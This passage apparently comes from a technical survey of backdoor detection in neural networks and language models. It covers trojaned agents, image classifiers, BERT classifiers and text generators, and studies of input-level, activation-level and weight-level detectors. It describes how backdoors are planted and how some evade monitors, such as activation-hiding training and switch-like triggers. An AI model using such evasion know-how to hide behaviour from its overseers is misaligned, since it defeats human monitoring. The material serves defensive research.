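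Attributions on clean inputs can reveal a backdoor because training rarely produces one that has no effect without its trigger. They should not reveal a backdoor that works like the term M·max(0, t₁ + t₂ − 1.5), which has no effect on the gradient at a clean input. But the same weights usually handle states with and without the trigger, so teaching an agent to walk into lava when it sees the trigger presumably also weakens its ordinary avoidance of lava. In one example from Reese and colleagues, the clean agent's attributions counted against moving into the lava, and the backdoored agent's did not.

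This can happen without changing what the agent does. Suppose turning away always scores 0. In the clean agent, moving forward scores 2 − 4L, where L is 1 if there is lava ahead and 0 otherwise. In the backdoored agent, it scores 1 − 1.5L as long as the trigger is absent. Both agents go forward when the path is clear and turn away from lava, so watching them play would reveal no difference. Yet the gradient of the forward score with respect to L is −4 in the clean agent and −1.5 in the backdoored one.

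The detector can tell whether a gradient of −1.5 is suspicious only because it has learned what clean and backdoored agents usually look like, so it needs labelled examples, as MNTD and the other meta-classifiers do. It also needs enough varied game states, including some where the backdoor has changed the agent's sensitivities. It would probably miss a backdoor that came close to a perfect switch.

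ICSI's weight statistics and the filter on single weights did as well as the Jacobian detector in the first version of the game, but slightly worse in the randomised version. The Jacobian detector's score of 0.98 on the randomised version is more impressive because the detector had not been tuned for it, although the three teams may not have used the same test agents.

### Can people spot an unknown shortcut?

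Attribution maps are mostly made for people to look at. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether such explanations reveal a shortcut that the user doesn't already suspect.

They trained models on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs, after adding a signal to every training image of one class. The signal was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. For example, they put the tag on all the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. Adding a signal in this way is very close to planting a backdoor with correctly labelled poisoned images. They counted a model as relying on the signal only if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class. They also trained normal models for comparison, and for these the figure was below 10%.

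The team tested four attribution methods: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation discards negative values while calculating the gradient. The table shows how similar the maps were for the hospital tag on hand X-rays, on a scale where identical maps score 1. The "ideal map" highlights only the tag.

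| | Tag present, model relies on it: similarity to ideal map | Tag present, model ignores it: similarity to ideal map | No tag: similarity between the two models' maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they also highlighted it considerably when the model ignored it. A user could easily conclude that a normal model relied on the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

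Adebayo and colleagues tested images without the tag and concluded that the methods don't expose an unknown signal. The last column supports this less clearly than one might expect. By the paper's rule of thumb, scores between 0.2 and 0.4 mean weak similarity, so three of the four methods produced noticeably different maps for the two models. But a user normally has only one model, and two normal models trained separately might differ as much. Such a difference is useful only to someone who knows how normal models vary, which SRI's detector learns from its labelled agents.

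The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely don't deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). They warned only some participants about possible spurious signals. Participants saw either SmoothGrad maps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the model's predictions.

Uninformed participants gave the flawed models a median rating of 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without one. The explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but not enough to reject the models. Among participants who had been warned, the median was still 3 with SmoothGrad. It fell to 2 only with TCAV, a method that measures how sensitive a model is to a concept the user names, such as "hospital tag". TCAV works well for confirming a suspicion, but the user has to suspect a particular concept before testing for it.

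*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how general this result is, arguing that some explanations may work even when the signal is unknown. It proposes a common scale for comparing types of explanation on this task.

### Attribution compared with feature synthesis

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) used planted backdoors to test a wider range of tools. They added 12 backdoors to a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Four responded to a small patch, such as a smiley face. Four responded to a visual style, such as a wood-grain look across the whole picture. The other four responded to an ordinary object in the photograph. One of these made the network label pictures containing a fork as "cicada". The patch and style backdoors worked 82–100% of the time, and the object backdoors worked 31–43% of the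 time.

The team made the attribution task as easy as possible by giving 16 methods 100 images that already contained a patch trigger. They then measured, pixel by pixel, how well each attribution map matched the patch's location. The baseline was an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using the model. Only occlusion beat it consistently. Five other methods, including the plain gradient and sampled Shapley values but not integrated gradients, were modestly better than the baseline on average.

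This seems to conflict with the good results of SentiNet and Februus. One difference is that matching a patch pixel by pixel is a stricter test than finding roughly the right region. SentiNet also checks its region by pasting it onto other images, so it can still reach a correct verdict from a mediocre map. The comparison suggests using attribution maps to find candidate regions, which then need to be tested.

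Casper and colleagues then tested feature synthesis, which creates images that produce a chosen output and needs no examples of the trigger. Trigger inversion is one form of it. They compared nine methods:

- TABOR, a descendant of Neural Cleanse, searches for a small trigger.
- Four versions of feature visualisation create images that strongly activate either the target class's output or neurons inside the network.
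- Adversarial patches are optimised directly as pixels.
- Two methods adjust an image generator so that it produces patches that fool the model. The generator keeps the patches looking more like real objects.
- SNAFUE, a new method, searches a collection of 265,457 natural images for those whose activations most resemble such generated patches, then keeps the ones that fool the model best.

The team divided 1,000 people into ten groups of 100. For each backdoor, nine groups each saw ten images from a different method, and the tenth saw the images from all nine methods. People chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Even with the best single method, they chose correctly slightly less than half the time. SNAFUE, the two generator methods and one version of feature visualisation did best, while TABOR showed little sign of success. Showing all the images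 together gave the best result, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant. No method helped people to recognise the style triggers.

These results favour synthesis in one respect, because it had some success without any triggered images, whereas most attribution methods struggled even with them. But the two halves of the study used different measures, so the methods can't be ranked directly. The task was also easier than a real search, because the participants chose from a list that included the right answer, and the researchers had aimed every method at the correct target class out of 1,000.

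In a follow-up competition, entrants had to identify four more object triggers in the same network, this time without a list of options (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*). The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries identified all four, two identified three and one identified only the spoon. A generator-based entry also set a new record on the original 12 backdoors, though the style triggers remained unsolved.

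TextCAVs, one of the two fully successful entries, is similar to feature attribution. It converts a word such as "carrot" into a direction in the network's activations, then uses the gradient to measure how much moving in that direction would raise the target class's score. It repeats this for a long list of words and reports the words to which the backdoored model is much more sensitive than a clean one. The gradients again became informative once the defender had a clean model for comparison. The method also requires a trigger that a word can describe.

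### Attribution to features inside the network

More recent studies apply attribution to patterns inside the network instead of pixels or words. Many use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a very large dictionary. Researchers call these items sparse features and hope each corresponds to something recognisable, such as a topic or a trigger.

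Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, studied language models that classify short texts. They compared a clean and a poisoned model on clean and triggered inputs, and measured how far the score of the attacker's class rose relative to that of the correct class. For backdoors planted with mislabelled examples in a news classifier, the rise broke down as follows:

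| Trigger | Trigger in the clean model | Poisoned weights on clean inputs | Extra rise when both are present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 0.7 | 2.9 | 23.5 |
| Phrase | 0.5 | 0.0 | 18.2 |
| Writing style | 0.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 |

The phrase backdoor behaves almost exactly like the two-part term in the earlier example. Its two parts are the poisoned weights and the trigger, and on clean inputs the poisoned weights have almost no effect on the score. Some individual sparse features show the same pattern. One activated at 14.1 on average when the poisoned model processed triggered text, and at most 0.5 in the other three combinations of model and text.

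With correctly labelled poison, between 10 and 16 of the 60 sparse features that contributed most depended on the combination of trigger and poisoned weights, compared with 27 to 35 for mislabelled poison. More of the 60 were also active on ordinary texts. Some had changed in the poisoned model whether or not the trigger was present. When the trigger was a rare word, 18 of the 60 had changed in this way, compared with only one for mislabelled poison. A backdoor made with correctly labelled poison may therefore be easier to detect from clean inputs, provided the defender has a clean model for comparison.

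Zeng and colleagues used their knowledge of the trigger to find these features, but they also tested a defence that doesn't require it. The defence looks for sparse features whose activations on incoming texts differ most from those on a small clean sample, and resets them to the values they have in the original pretrained model. On news topics and film reviews, this reduced attack success rates from above 91% to at most 15.2%, and left accuracy at most 4.1 percentage points below that of a model with no backdoor. These are best-case figures, because the team reported the lowest attack success rate they could reach with little loss of accuracy. Like SentiNet, the defence works on inputs that may contain the trigger, so it can't rule out a backdoor before those inputs arrive.

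Work on image classifiers has the same gap. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* identifies directions in a model's activations that correspond to a backdoor and uses them to remove it, but finding these directions requires knowing the trigger. The paper leaves finding them without knowing the trigger to future work.

How well feature attribution works also depends on the form of the trigger. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), integrated gradients clearly singled out a trigger word, but gave more diffuse attributions when the trigger wasn't a particular word.

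Even when the trigger is present, a high attribution doesn't prove that a feature controls the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines a language model that switches to French when it sees a trigger. In a late layer of one model, three sparse features ranked among the 20 highest attributions on 92%, 92% and 68% of triggered prompts. But a feature in such a layer can score highly just because it helps to produce French words, and changing it may leave the backdoor working. The paper therefore treats attribution as supporting evidence and also tests the effect of switching a feature off or strengthening it.

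## Detecting anomalous inputs while the model is running

SentiNet and Februus search each incoming image for one suspicious region. Other run-time detectors compare how the model processes the whole input with how it processes inputs known to be clean, so they need a reliable sample of normal behaviour.

### Does the answer survive a disturbance?

Most triggers work on any image. If a sticker makes the model classify every sign as a speed-limit sign, it will probably still do so when someone blends another picture over the sign. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, turn this into a test:

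1. Blend the incoming image with each of N randomly chosen clean images.
2. Run the model on every blend and record the class probabilities p_i.
3. Calculate the entropy of each blend, −Σ p_i·log₂ p_i, which is zero when the model is certain and grows as it becomes less sure.
4. Average the N entropies and flag the image if the result is unusually low.

Suppose the model still labels a stickered stop sign "speed limit" in 97 of 100 blends, with an entropy of 0.01 bits each time. In the other three, it is split evenly between two classes, so the entropy is 1 bit. The average entropy is (97 × 0.01 + 3 × 1)/100 ≈ 0.04 bits. For a clean stop sign, the answers vary more across blends. The model might be nearly certain in 20 blends (0.01 bits each), split evenly between two classes in 50 (1 bit each) and split evenly between four in 30 (2 bits each). The average is then (20 × 0.01 + 50 × 1 + 30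 × 2)/100 ≈ 1.1 bits.

The formula measures how unsure the model is about each blend, not how often its answer changes. If the model confidently gave a different answer for every blend of a clean image, the average would be close to zero and the method would wrongly flag the image. The method therefore works only if blending makes the model less certain about clean images.

The defender sets the threshold using only clean images. On CIFAR-10, the entropy of clean images averaged 0.97, with a standard deviation of 0.30. If the values follow a bell curve, 1% of them lie below 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 ≈ 0.27, so a threshold there should give a false positive rate of about 1%. Gao and colleagues used 0.28 and missed none of 2,000 triggered images. On handwritten digits with a small square trigger, they missed 1.85% of triggered images at the same false positive rate. To get the miss rate below 1%,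 they had to raise the false positive rate to 3%.

STRIP needs only the class probabilities, so it can work through a web service that returns them. On road signs, ten blends were enough, and the check added 6.1 milliseconds to the 4.6 that the prediction took. STRIP also detected a trigger made of a faint cartoon covering the whole picture. Neural Cleanse tends to miss triggers that large.

The test is much weaker if the trigger works only on inputs from certain classes, because blending can hide the features that the backdoor requires besides the trigger. Gao and colleagues found that the entropies of these triggered inputs still differed from those of clean ones, but a defender would need examples of triggered inputs to use the difference.

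### Measuring how far activations are from normal

A defender with access to the activations can measure directly whether they look unusual. The Mahalanobis distance of an input with activations z is

√[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

where μ is the average of the activations on clean inputs and Σ is their covariance matrix. Dividing by the covariance takes account of which combinations of values are common. Suppose two activations each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the average in the ordinary sense, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9. Neither value is strange by itself in the second point, but the two rarely occur together.

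The covariance is hard to estimate when an input has hundreds of activations and the defender has perhaps a thousand clean examples. Some directions will appear to have almost no variance by chance, and dividing by a number close to zero makes harmless differences look enormous. Xian, Wang and colleagues, in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* (2023), therefore mix the estimate S with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

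(1 − β)·S + β·(average variance)·I.

If two directions have estimated variances of 100 and 0.01, and β = 0.1, the mixture has variances of about 95 and 5, so the ratio between them falls from 10,000 to about 19.

The table gives the AUC of this score and of STRIP in the team's tests.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10: STRIP | CIFAR-10: Mahalanobis | German road signs: STRIP | German road signs: Mahalanobis |
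|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Blended picture | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Warping | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Faint waves, correct labels | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Works on certain classes only | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

STRIP usually rated warped images as more normal than clean ones (AUC 0.39), probably because blending in a second picture disrupts a slight warp as much as it disrupts the objects in the image. The Mahalanobis score did at least as well in every row but was far from perfect on road signs with the last two triggers. It used activations from near the end of the network, where Jebreel and colleagues found that clean and triggered inputs can overlap, so an earlier layer might have worked better.

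### A guaranteed false positive rate

Xian and colleagues also show how to choose a threshold with a guarantee, whatever score the defender uses. The defender scores n clean inputs and picks the threshold λ for which the share of clean scores at or below λ is

1 − α + √[ln(2/δ)/(2n)].

If future clean inputs come from the same distribution, the false positive rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. The square root is a safety margin that accounts for setting the threshold from a limited sample. With 1,000 clean inputs, α = 5% and δ = 5%, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so the threshold has to lie above 99.3% of the clean scores. Lowering α to 1% would require more than 18,000 clean inputs, because with 1,000 the margin is larger than α.

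The formula is more cautious than necessary. Suppose the defender uses the highest of 1,000 clean scores as the threshold. The actual false positive rate can exceed p only if none of the 1,000 inputs came from the highest-scoring fraction p, which happens with probability (1 − p)^1000. By the rule of three, the rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. Strictly, both guarantees require the defender to calculate μ and Σ from different clean inputs than those used to set the threshold.

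Neither calculation says anything about how many triggered inputs the detector will catch. For that, Xian and colleagues use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. It states that among all tests with a given false positive rate, the one with the highest detection rate compares how probable the observation is under each of the two explanations. The defender normally can't calculate this because the trigger is unknown. But the team proves that in a simple case the backdoored model gives the trigger away. The clean inputs have to follow a bell-shaped distribution, the classifier has to be linear, and the trigger has to add a fixed vector γ of known length to every input. Only one γ is then consistent with a given backdoored classifier, if the attacker chose the most effective one. The most powerful test flags an input z when

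zᵀΣ⁻¹z − (z − γ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − γ)

is large. The first term is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the average clean input, and the second is the squared distance from the average triggered one.

In a real network γ is unknown, so the practical score keeps only the first term, which can make detection much less accurate. Suppose there are 500 independent activations with a standard deviation of 1, and the trigger shifts them by 5 in one direction. A test based on that direction would have an AUC above 0.999. The squared Mahalanobis distance adds up the squared deviations in all 500 directions. For clean inputs it averages 500 with a standard deviation of about 32, and the trigger adds only 25, which gives an AUC of about 0.71. The good results in the table therefore come from triggers that shift the activations a long way, and the proof of optimality doesn't apply to the score that produced them.

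### A second model that responds only to the backdoor

*BaDExpert* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) obtains information about the backdoor from the suspect model without reconstructing the trigger. The method briefly trains a copy of the model on clean images with deliberately wrong labels. The copy loses the ability to classify ordinary images but still responds to the trigger. A likely reason is that none of the mislabelled images contains the trigger, so the training has little effect on the weights that respond to it.

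The team trains another copy on clean images with the correct labels, which preserves the ordinary task and tends to weaken the backdoor. When an input arrives, the original model gives an answer y, and the detector calculates

(confidence of the correctly trained copy in y) / (confidence of the mislabelled copy in y).

For a stickered stop sign that the original model labels "speed limit", the two confidences might be 0.30 and 0.95, a ratio of about 0.3. For a clean stop sign labelled "stop", they might be 0.97 and 0.02, a ratio of about 49. The detector flags inputs with a low ratio.

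Against 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, the method had an average AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.70 for STRIP, and scored at least 0.96 on every attack. Rejecting the images it flagged reduced the average attack success rate from 97.2% to 5.1% and lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. The method detected backdoors planted by editing weights as well as by poisoning data. The team used 2,000 clean images. With only 200, the AUC against a blended-picture trigger fell to about 0.90.

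The method assumes that a model can lose its ordinary skills without losing the backdoor. Xie and colleagues tested this assumption with a backdoor that changes each class label to the neighbouring one, so the attacker's chosen label depends on recognising the original object. The AUC was 0.955, but it fell to 0.87 against an attack that the team designed with knowledge of the method. For natural triggers in clean models it was 0.92, so the mislabelled copy evidently also keeps some shortcuts that nobody planted.

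### The same answer for a different reason

In 2022, Paul Christiano proposed a more general aim for run-time detection in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to flag cases where the usual explanation for a model's output no longer applies. In Christiano's example, a model predicts what cameras watching a diamond in a vault will show. The model usually predicts a picture of a diamond because it expects the diamond to stay where it is. But if a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the model may correctly predict the same picture for a different reason.

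A mechanistic detector flags inputs that the model processes in an unusual way, whether or not the inputs themselves are unusual. A stop sign covered in snow may look like nothing in the training data, yet the model may recognise it by its eight sides, as it does any other stop sign. A stop sign with a yellow Post-it may look ordinary, since people do put stickers on signs, even though the model's answer depends on the sticker rather than the sign. A detector of unusual inputs would flag the snowy sign, whereas a perfect mechanistic detector would flag only the one with the Post-it.

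Backdoors are a convenient test of the idea because the researcher knows which inputs the model handles differently. Christiano expects recognising a triggered input to be far easier than finding a backdoor in a model without seeing the trigger. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of the "reason" for a network's output. The Alignment Research Center has been looking for a mathematical one, while experimenters have so far relied on measurable substitutes, such as activations and attributions.

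### Experiments with Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues at EleutherAI (2023) tested these substitutes on language models trained to answer yes-or-no questions correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained Bob. In the addition task, for example, the faulty rule was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high. The detector learned what was normal from Alice's easy questions, then had to tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. For each layer, the team trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from that layer's activations whether a statement is true. They then calculated the Mahalanobis distance of the probes' outputs. The average AUC over 11 tasks was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the kind of probe.

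These results may have been inflated, because the detector could succeed just by detecting that the name wasn't Alice. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones and tested the detectors on names that hadn't appeared in the trusted examples. Detection became harder on most tasks. The table gives average AUCs for detectors that learned only from trusted examples. The local outlier factor measures whether a point lies in a sparser area than its nearest neighbours do.

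| What the detector measures | Scoring rule | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Estimated effect of each component on the answer | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Estimated effect of each component on a probe | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Sparse features | Number never active on trusted examples | – | 0.74 |
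| Sensitivity to rephrasing the question | Size of the change | 0.51 | – |

The methods in the third and fourth rows come closest to measuring why the model gave its answer, but they did no better than plain activations. The sparse-feature scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the plain Mahalanobis scores across tasks and layers. Attribution scores were more independent of the activation scores and occasionally did slightly better than chance where activations failed, but simply combining the two didn't help.

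Detection performance depended more on the task than on the detector. On Llama, the average AUC across all detectors was between 0.89 and 0.97 for the five arithmetic tasks. It was only 0.49 for judging whether a city had more than 30,000 people and 0.53 for judging whether a review was positive, although the model had learned Bob's behaviour in both. In a project update, EleutherAI attributed most of the variation to the distance between the average activations for Alice and Bob, relative to the overall spread. The group concluded that these methods could fail to reliably detect anomalous behaviour of practical importance, and stopped prioritising the work.

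Results were better when the detector examined a whole batch of test questions at once. A score adapted from SPECTRE, which finds directions in which the batch varies more than the trusted data, reached 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. A service could use this to review past inputs, but it wouldn't stop the first attack.

### Shaking the weights instead of the input

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, got much better results by measuring something other than activations. Their method makes many slightly altered versions of the model's weights, all of which still work well on trusted examples. For each version, it records the loss on every trusted example and on the incoming input, taking the original model's own answer as the label. If two inputs depend on the same weights, their losses should rise and fall together. Here is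 an invented example with five versions of the weights:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Correlation with the trusted example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted example | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | – |
| Clean input | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| Triggered input | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The detector averages the correlations over the trusted examples and flags an input if the average is low. For images, it averages within each class and uses the highest class average, since a clean picture of a cat needs to resemble only the trusted pictures of cats. According to the team, this works because a backdoor has to leave clean accuracy intact, so it must rely mostly on weight changes that hardly affect clean predictions.

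The language-model tests used three backdoors that made a model reply with an insult. The first was triggered by a fixed tag in the prompt, and the second by a short biography implying that the user was a software engineer. Training for the third also penalised the model if its activations on triggered and clean inputs were easy to separate. TED, one of the methods compared, tracks how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer. All figures are AUCs.

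| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | TED | Loss correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Software engineer | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Trained to hide in the activations | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The software-engineer backdoor has a semantic trigger, so the prompt contains nothing unusual. Language models also normally recognise people's professions, which probably explains why the Mahalanobis distance performed close to chance. The 1.00 in the last row is less conclusive than it looks, because the training was designed to defeat detectors that use activations rather than this detector.

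On image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues report a defence effectiveness rating, which is

(drop in attack success rate − drop in clean accuracy + 1)/2.

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores close to 1 if the attack worked almost every time without it. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the new method averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for STRIP, the best of seven older defences. Both are best-case figures because the team chose the thresholds that gave the highest scores. With 0.1% poisoned, the new method scored 0.63 and the best older defence 0.59. Some of that decline may reflect weaker attacks, since even a perfect defence can score at most 0.65 against a backdoor that works only 30% of the time.

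The method takes much more computation than a Mahalanobis score, so Keenan and colleagues suggest first screening inputs with an activation monitor that needs little computation, then running the method only on the suspicious ones. This should work for the fixed tag. For the software-engineer backdoor, a monitor with an AUC of 0.55 would have to flag nearly every input to avoid missing many of the triggered ones.

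### Drifting data and harmless anomalies

A sample of normal behaviour goes out of date when the inputs change. Suppose a new camera lowers the average STRIP entropy of clean photographs from 0.97 to 0.80 and leaves the spread at 0.30. With the threshold still at 0.28, the false positive rate would rise from about 1% to about 4%. The guarantee from Xian and colleagues would no longer apply, because it requires new clean inputs to come from the same distribution as the old ones.

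Detectors can do badly after such a change. In one of the EleutherAI tasks, a set of science questions, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy trusted examples and "false" for over 99% of the hard test examples. The average AUC on Mistral was 0.52. Johnston and colleagues hadn't intended such an extreme shift, but a defender may well have trusted labels only for easy cases and need the detector most on hard ones. Keenan and colleagues mention updating the threshold from the scores of recent inputs. The threshold would then follow gradual drift, but a steady stream of triggered inputs would move it too.

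A detector may correctly flag an input that does no harm. Bob's faulty rules often give the right answer, and the detectors flagged those cases about as well as the wrong ones. With Mahalanobis distances on Mistral, the AUC was 0.83 on questions where Alice and Bob agreed and 0.79 where they disagreed. This counts as a success under the definition of mechanistic anomaly detection, because the model did reach its answer in a different way. But someone who wants to catch wrong answers would have to check every flagged question, and when triggered inputs are rare, most alarms may be harmless.

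Comparing flagged inputs with each other could reduce the work of checking them. Keenan and colleagues gave a backdoored CIFAR-10 model clean images, triggered images, adversarial examples and photographs of house numbers. Based on correlations between the inputs' losses, the house numbers fell into their own groups, well away from the triggered images. An investigator could then check a few inputs from each group instead of all of them, if enough had accumulated to form groups.

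## Backdoors in text classifiers and language models

A trigger can also be a word. In *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) give the example of a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. It correctly labels a review that praises an actor's "brilliant over-acting" as positive, but labels it negative when someone puts the word "entirely" in front.

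Words are harder to reconstruct than pixels because trigger inversion improves its guess in small steps. A language model processes text as discrete tokens, with no intermediate steps between one token and another. The model converts each token into a list of numbers that a search can change smoothly, but the search usually ends at a point that matches no real token, and moving to the nearest one can undo the effect. Trying every phrase isn't practical either. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, which gives about 2.6 × 10²² five-token phrases. When Lyu and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse on BERT classifiers, its AUC was between 0.46 and 0.57.

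Models that write text also have no short list of target classes to check one by one, because they can produce any text.

### Searching through mixtures of words

Two TrojAI methods, PICCOLO and DBS, make the search smooth by allowing a mixture of words at each position in the trigger. In DBS, token i gets the weight

w_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

where the search adjusts the numbers z and T is called the temperature. Suppose there are three tokens with z = 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which is a mixture that nobody could type. At T = 0.2 the first token has a weight of 0.99, so the mixture is almost a real word. Starting at a low temperature tends to trap the search on a word that doesn't work, so DBS lowers the temperature gradually.

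PICCOLO uses the mixture to list likely trigger words, then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them, so it doesn't need to find the exact trigger. Reese and colleagues report an AUC of around 0.9 on 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored. DBS detected backdoors more accurately than four other search methods on the models tested.

Recovering triggers from models that generate text has been much harder. Khilar cites a competition on the Pythia language models in which gradient-based searches had a recall of about 0.16, roughly the same as sampling sentences at random.

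### Attention that moves to the trigger

Other detectors look for signs of a backdoor inside the model. BERT and most later language models are built from attention heads. For each token, a head calculates weights that add up to one and determine how much the token draws on each token in the text. In the film review, for example, most tokens might give their largest weight to "brilliant".

Lyu and colleagues found that inserting the trigger often moved this focus to the trigger, regardless of the rest of the review. They call this attention focus drifting. The table gives the percentage of models in which it happened in at least one attention head, as a range across four review datasets.

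| Normal focus of the head | Backdoored models | Clean models |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly positive or negative words | 74–82 | 5–16 |
| Separators, such as commas and full stops | 80–93 | 0–1 |
| Other words | 81–91 | 12–28 |

The team switched off the drifting heads to test whether they caused the wrong answers. On one collection, accuracy on triggered reviews rose by 31 percentage points. The trigger had worked on about 97% of reviews, so the models still misclassified roughly two-thirds of the triggered reviews. Attention drift therefore seems to be only part of the mechanism, although switching off heads may also have damaged the models.

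The team's detector, AttenTD, isn't given the trigger, so it tries 5,486 neutral words one at a time. It keeps any word that changes the model's output on at least 90% of a set of clean sentences, and also builds phrases from the most effective words. It flags the model if any of these candidates makes the model's attention drift. Its AUC was between 0.94 and 0.97, but the test probably favoured it. The team chose the word and phrase triggers from a published list of neutral words, and the detector's candidates appear to come from the same source, so they might not include a made-up trigger word.

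Measuring attention on ordinary text alone doesn't reveal a backdoor. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that, on clean inputs, the average entropy of the attention weights, a measure of how widely they are spread, was about the same in clean and backdoored models. An attention detector therefore needs a way to find words that at least partly activate the backdoor.

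### One detector for several tasks

Attention heads differ between network designs, so a detector that relies on them may need retuning for each design. *Task-Agnostic Detector for Insertion-Based Backdoor Attacks* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces TABDet, which uses only the model's final outputs. In one example, a clean model gives the correct label for "Today is really a good day" a probability of 0.9999, while a backdoored model whose trigger is "really" gives that label 0.0026.

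TABDet inserts each of 62,599 candidate phrases at two positions in eight clean texts, which takes about a million runs of the model. The method can work even if the exact trigger is not among the candidates, because some may be close enough to it to lower the model's confidence in the correct answer.

Averaging the results would hide a large effect from a few candidates. Suppose ten candidates lower the logarithm of the correct label's probability by 6 and the rest have no effect. The average falls by only about 0.001, but the lowest 0.01% of values, about six of them, are all near −6. TABDet therefore summarises the distribution with histograms and with quantiles spaced closely at the extremes. A small neural network, trained on models known to be clean or backdoored, then classifies the summary.

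The summary has a standard form, so the same detector can handle models that classify sentences, find answers in a passage or label names in a text. Training it on all three kinds of model together also helps when there are few labelled models for any one task. According to Lyu and colleagues, it outperformed detectors designed for single tasks. But it needs the correct answer for each clean text, which makes it hard to apply to a chatbot.

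### Finding the attacker's text instead of the trigger

An attacker may have trained a generator, which has no list of target classes, to produce one fixed text. BAIT, another TrojAI method, searches for that text rather than the trigger. Suppose the text is "Click this link for more information". The defender gives the model a range of ordinary prompts and adds the word "Click" after each one, as if the model had already begun its answer. A backdoored model is likely to continue with "this link for more information" whatever the prompt, while a clean model's continuation should vary with the prompt. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token and flags the model if one of them leads to a continuation that is consistently very probable across the prompts.

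Reese and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.98 for BAIT, compared with 0.61 for five methods that search for a trigger and a target together. BAIT also scored perfectly in the TrojAI language-model round they describe. It can't find a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, because the output the attacker wants then differs from one request to the next.

Memorisation scores use a related idea. They assume that the trigger and its response form a rare sequence that the model has learned by heart. For a sequence with a first part x and a second part y, the score is

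P(x, y) · log[P(x, y) / (P(x)·P(y))].

The fraction inside the logarithm is how many times more likely y becomes when x comes before it. In a memorised sequence, y might have a probability of 0.9 after x but one in a million otherwise, so the fraction is 900,000 and its base-2 logarithm is about 19.8. For an ordinary continuation that becomes 20 times more likely, from 0.01 to 0.2, the logarithm is about 4.3. If x has a probability of one in a million in both cases, the memorised sequence scores about 20 times higher overall.

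The detector generates sequences from the model, splits each one where the score is highest, and treats very high scores as evidence of a backdoor. In one TrojAI language-model round it ranked the models perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00, but its predictions were not very confident. Its cross-entropy was 0.28, which is what a detector would get by giving the right answer a probability of 76% every time. A famous quotation should also score highly, so the method may need a threshold based on clean models that have memorised similar text.

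### Microsoft's trigger scanner

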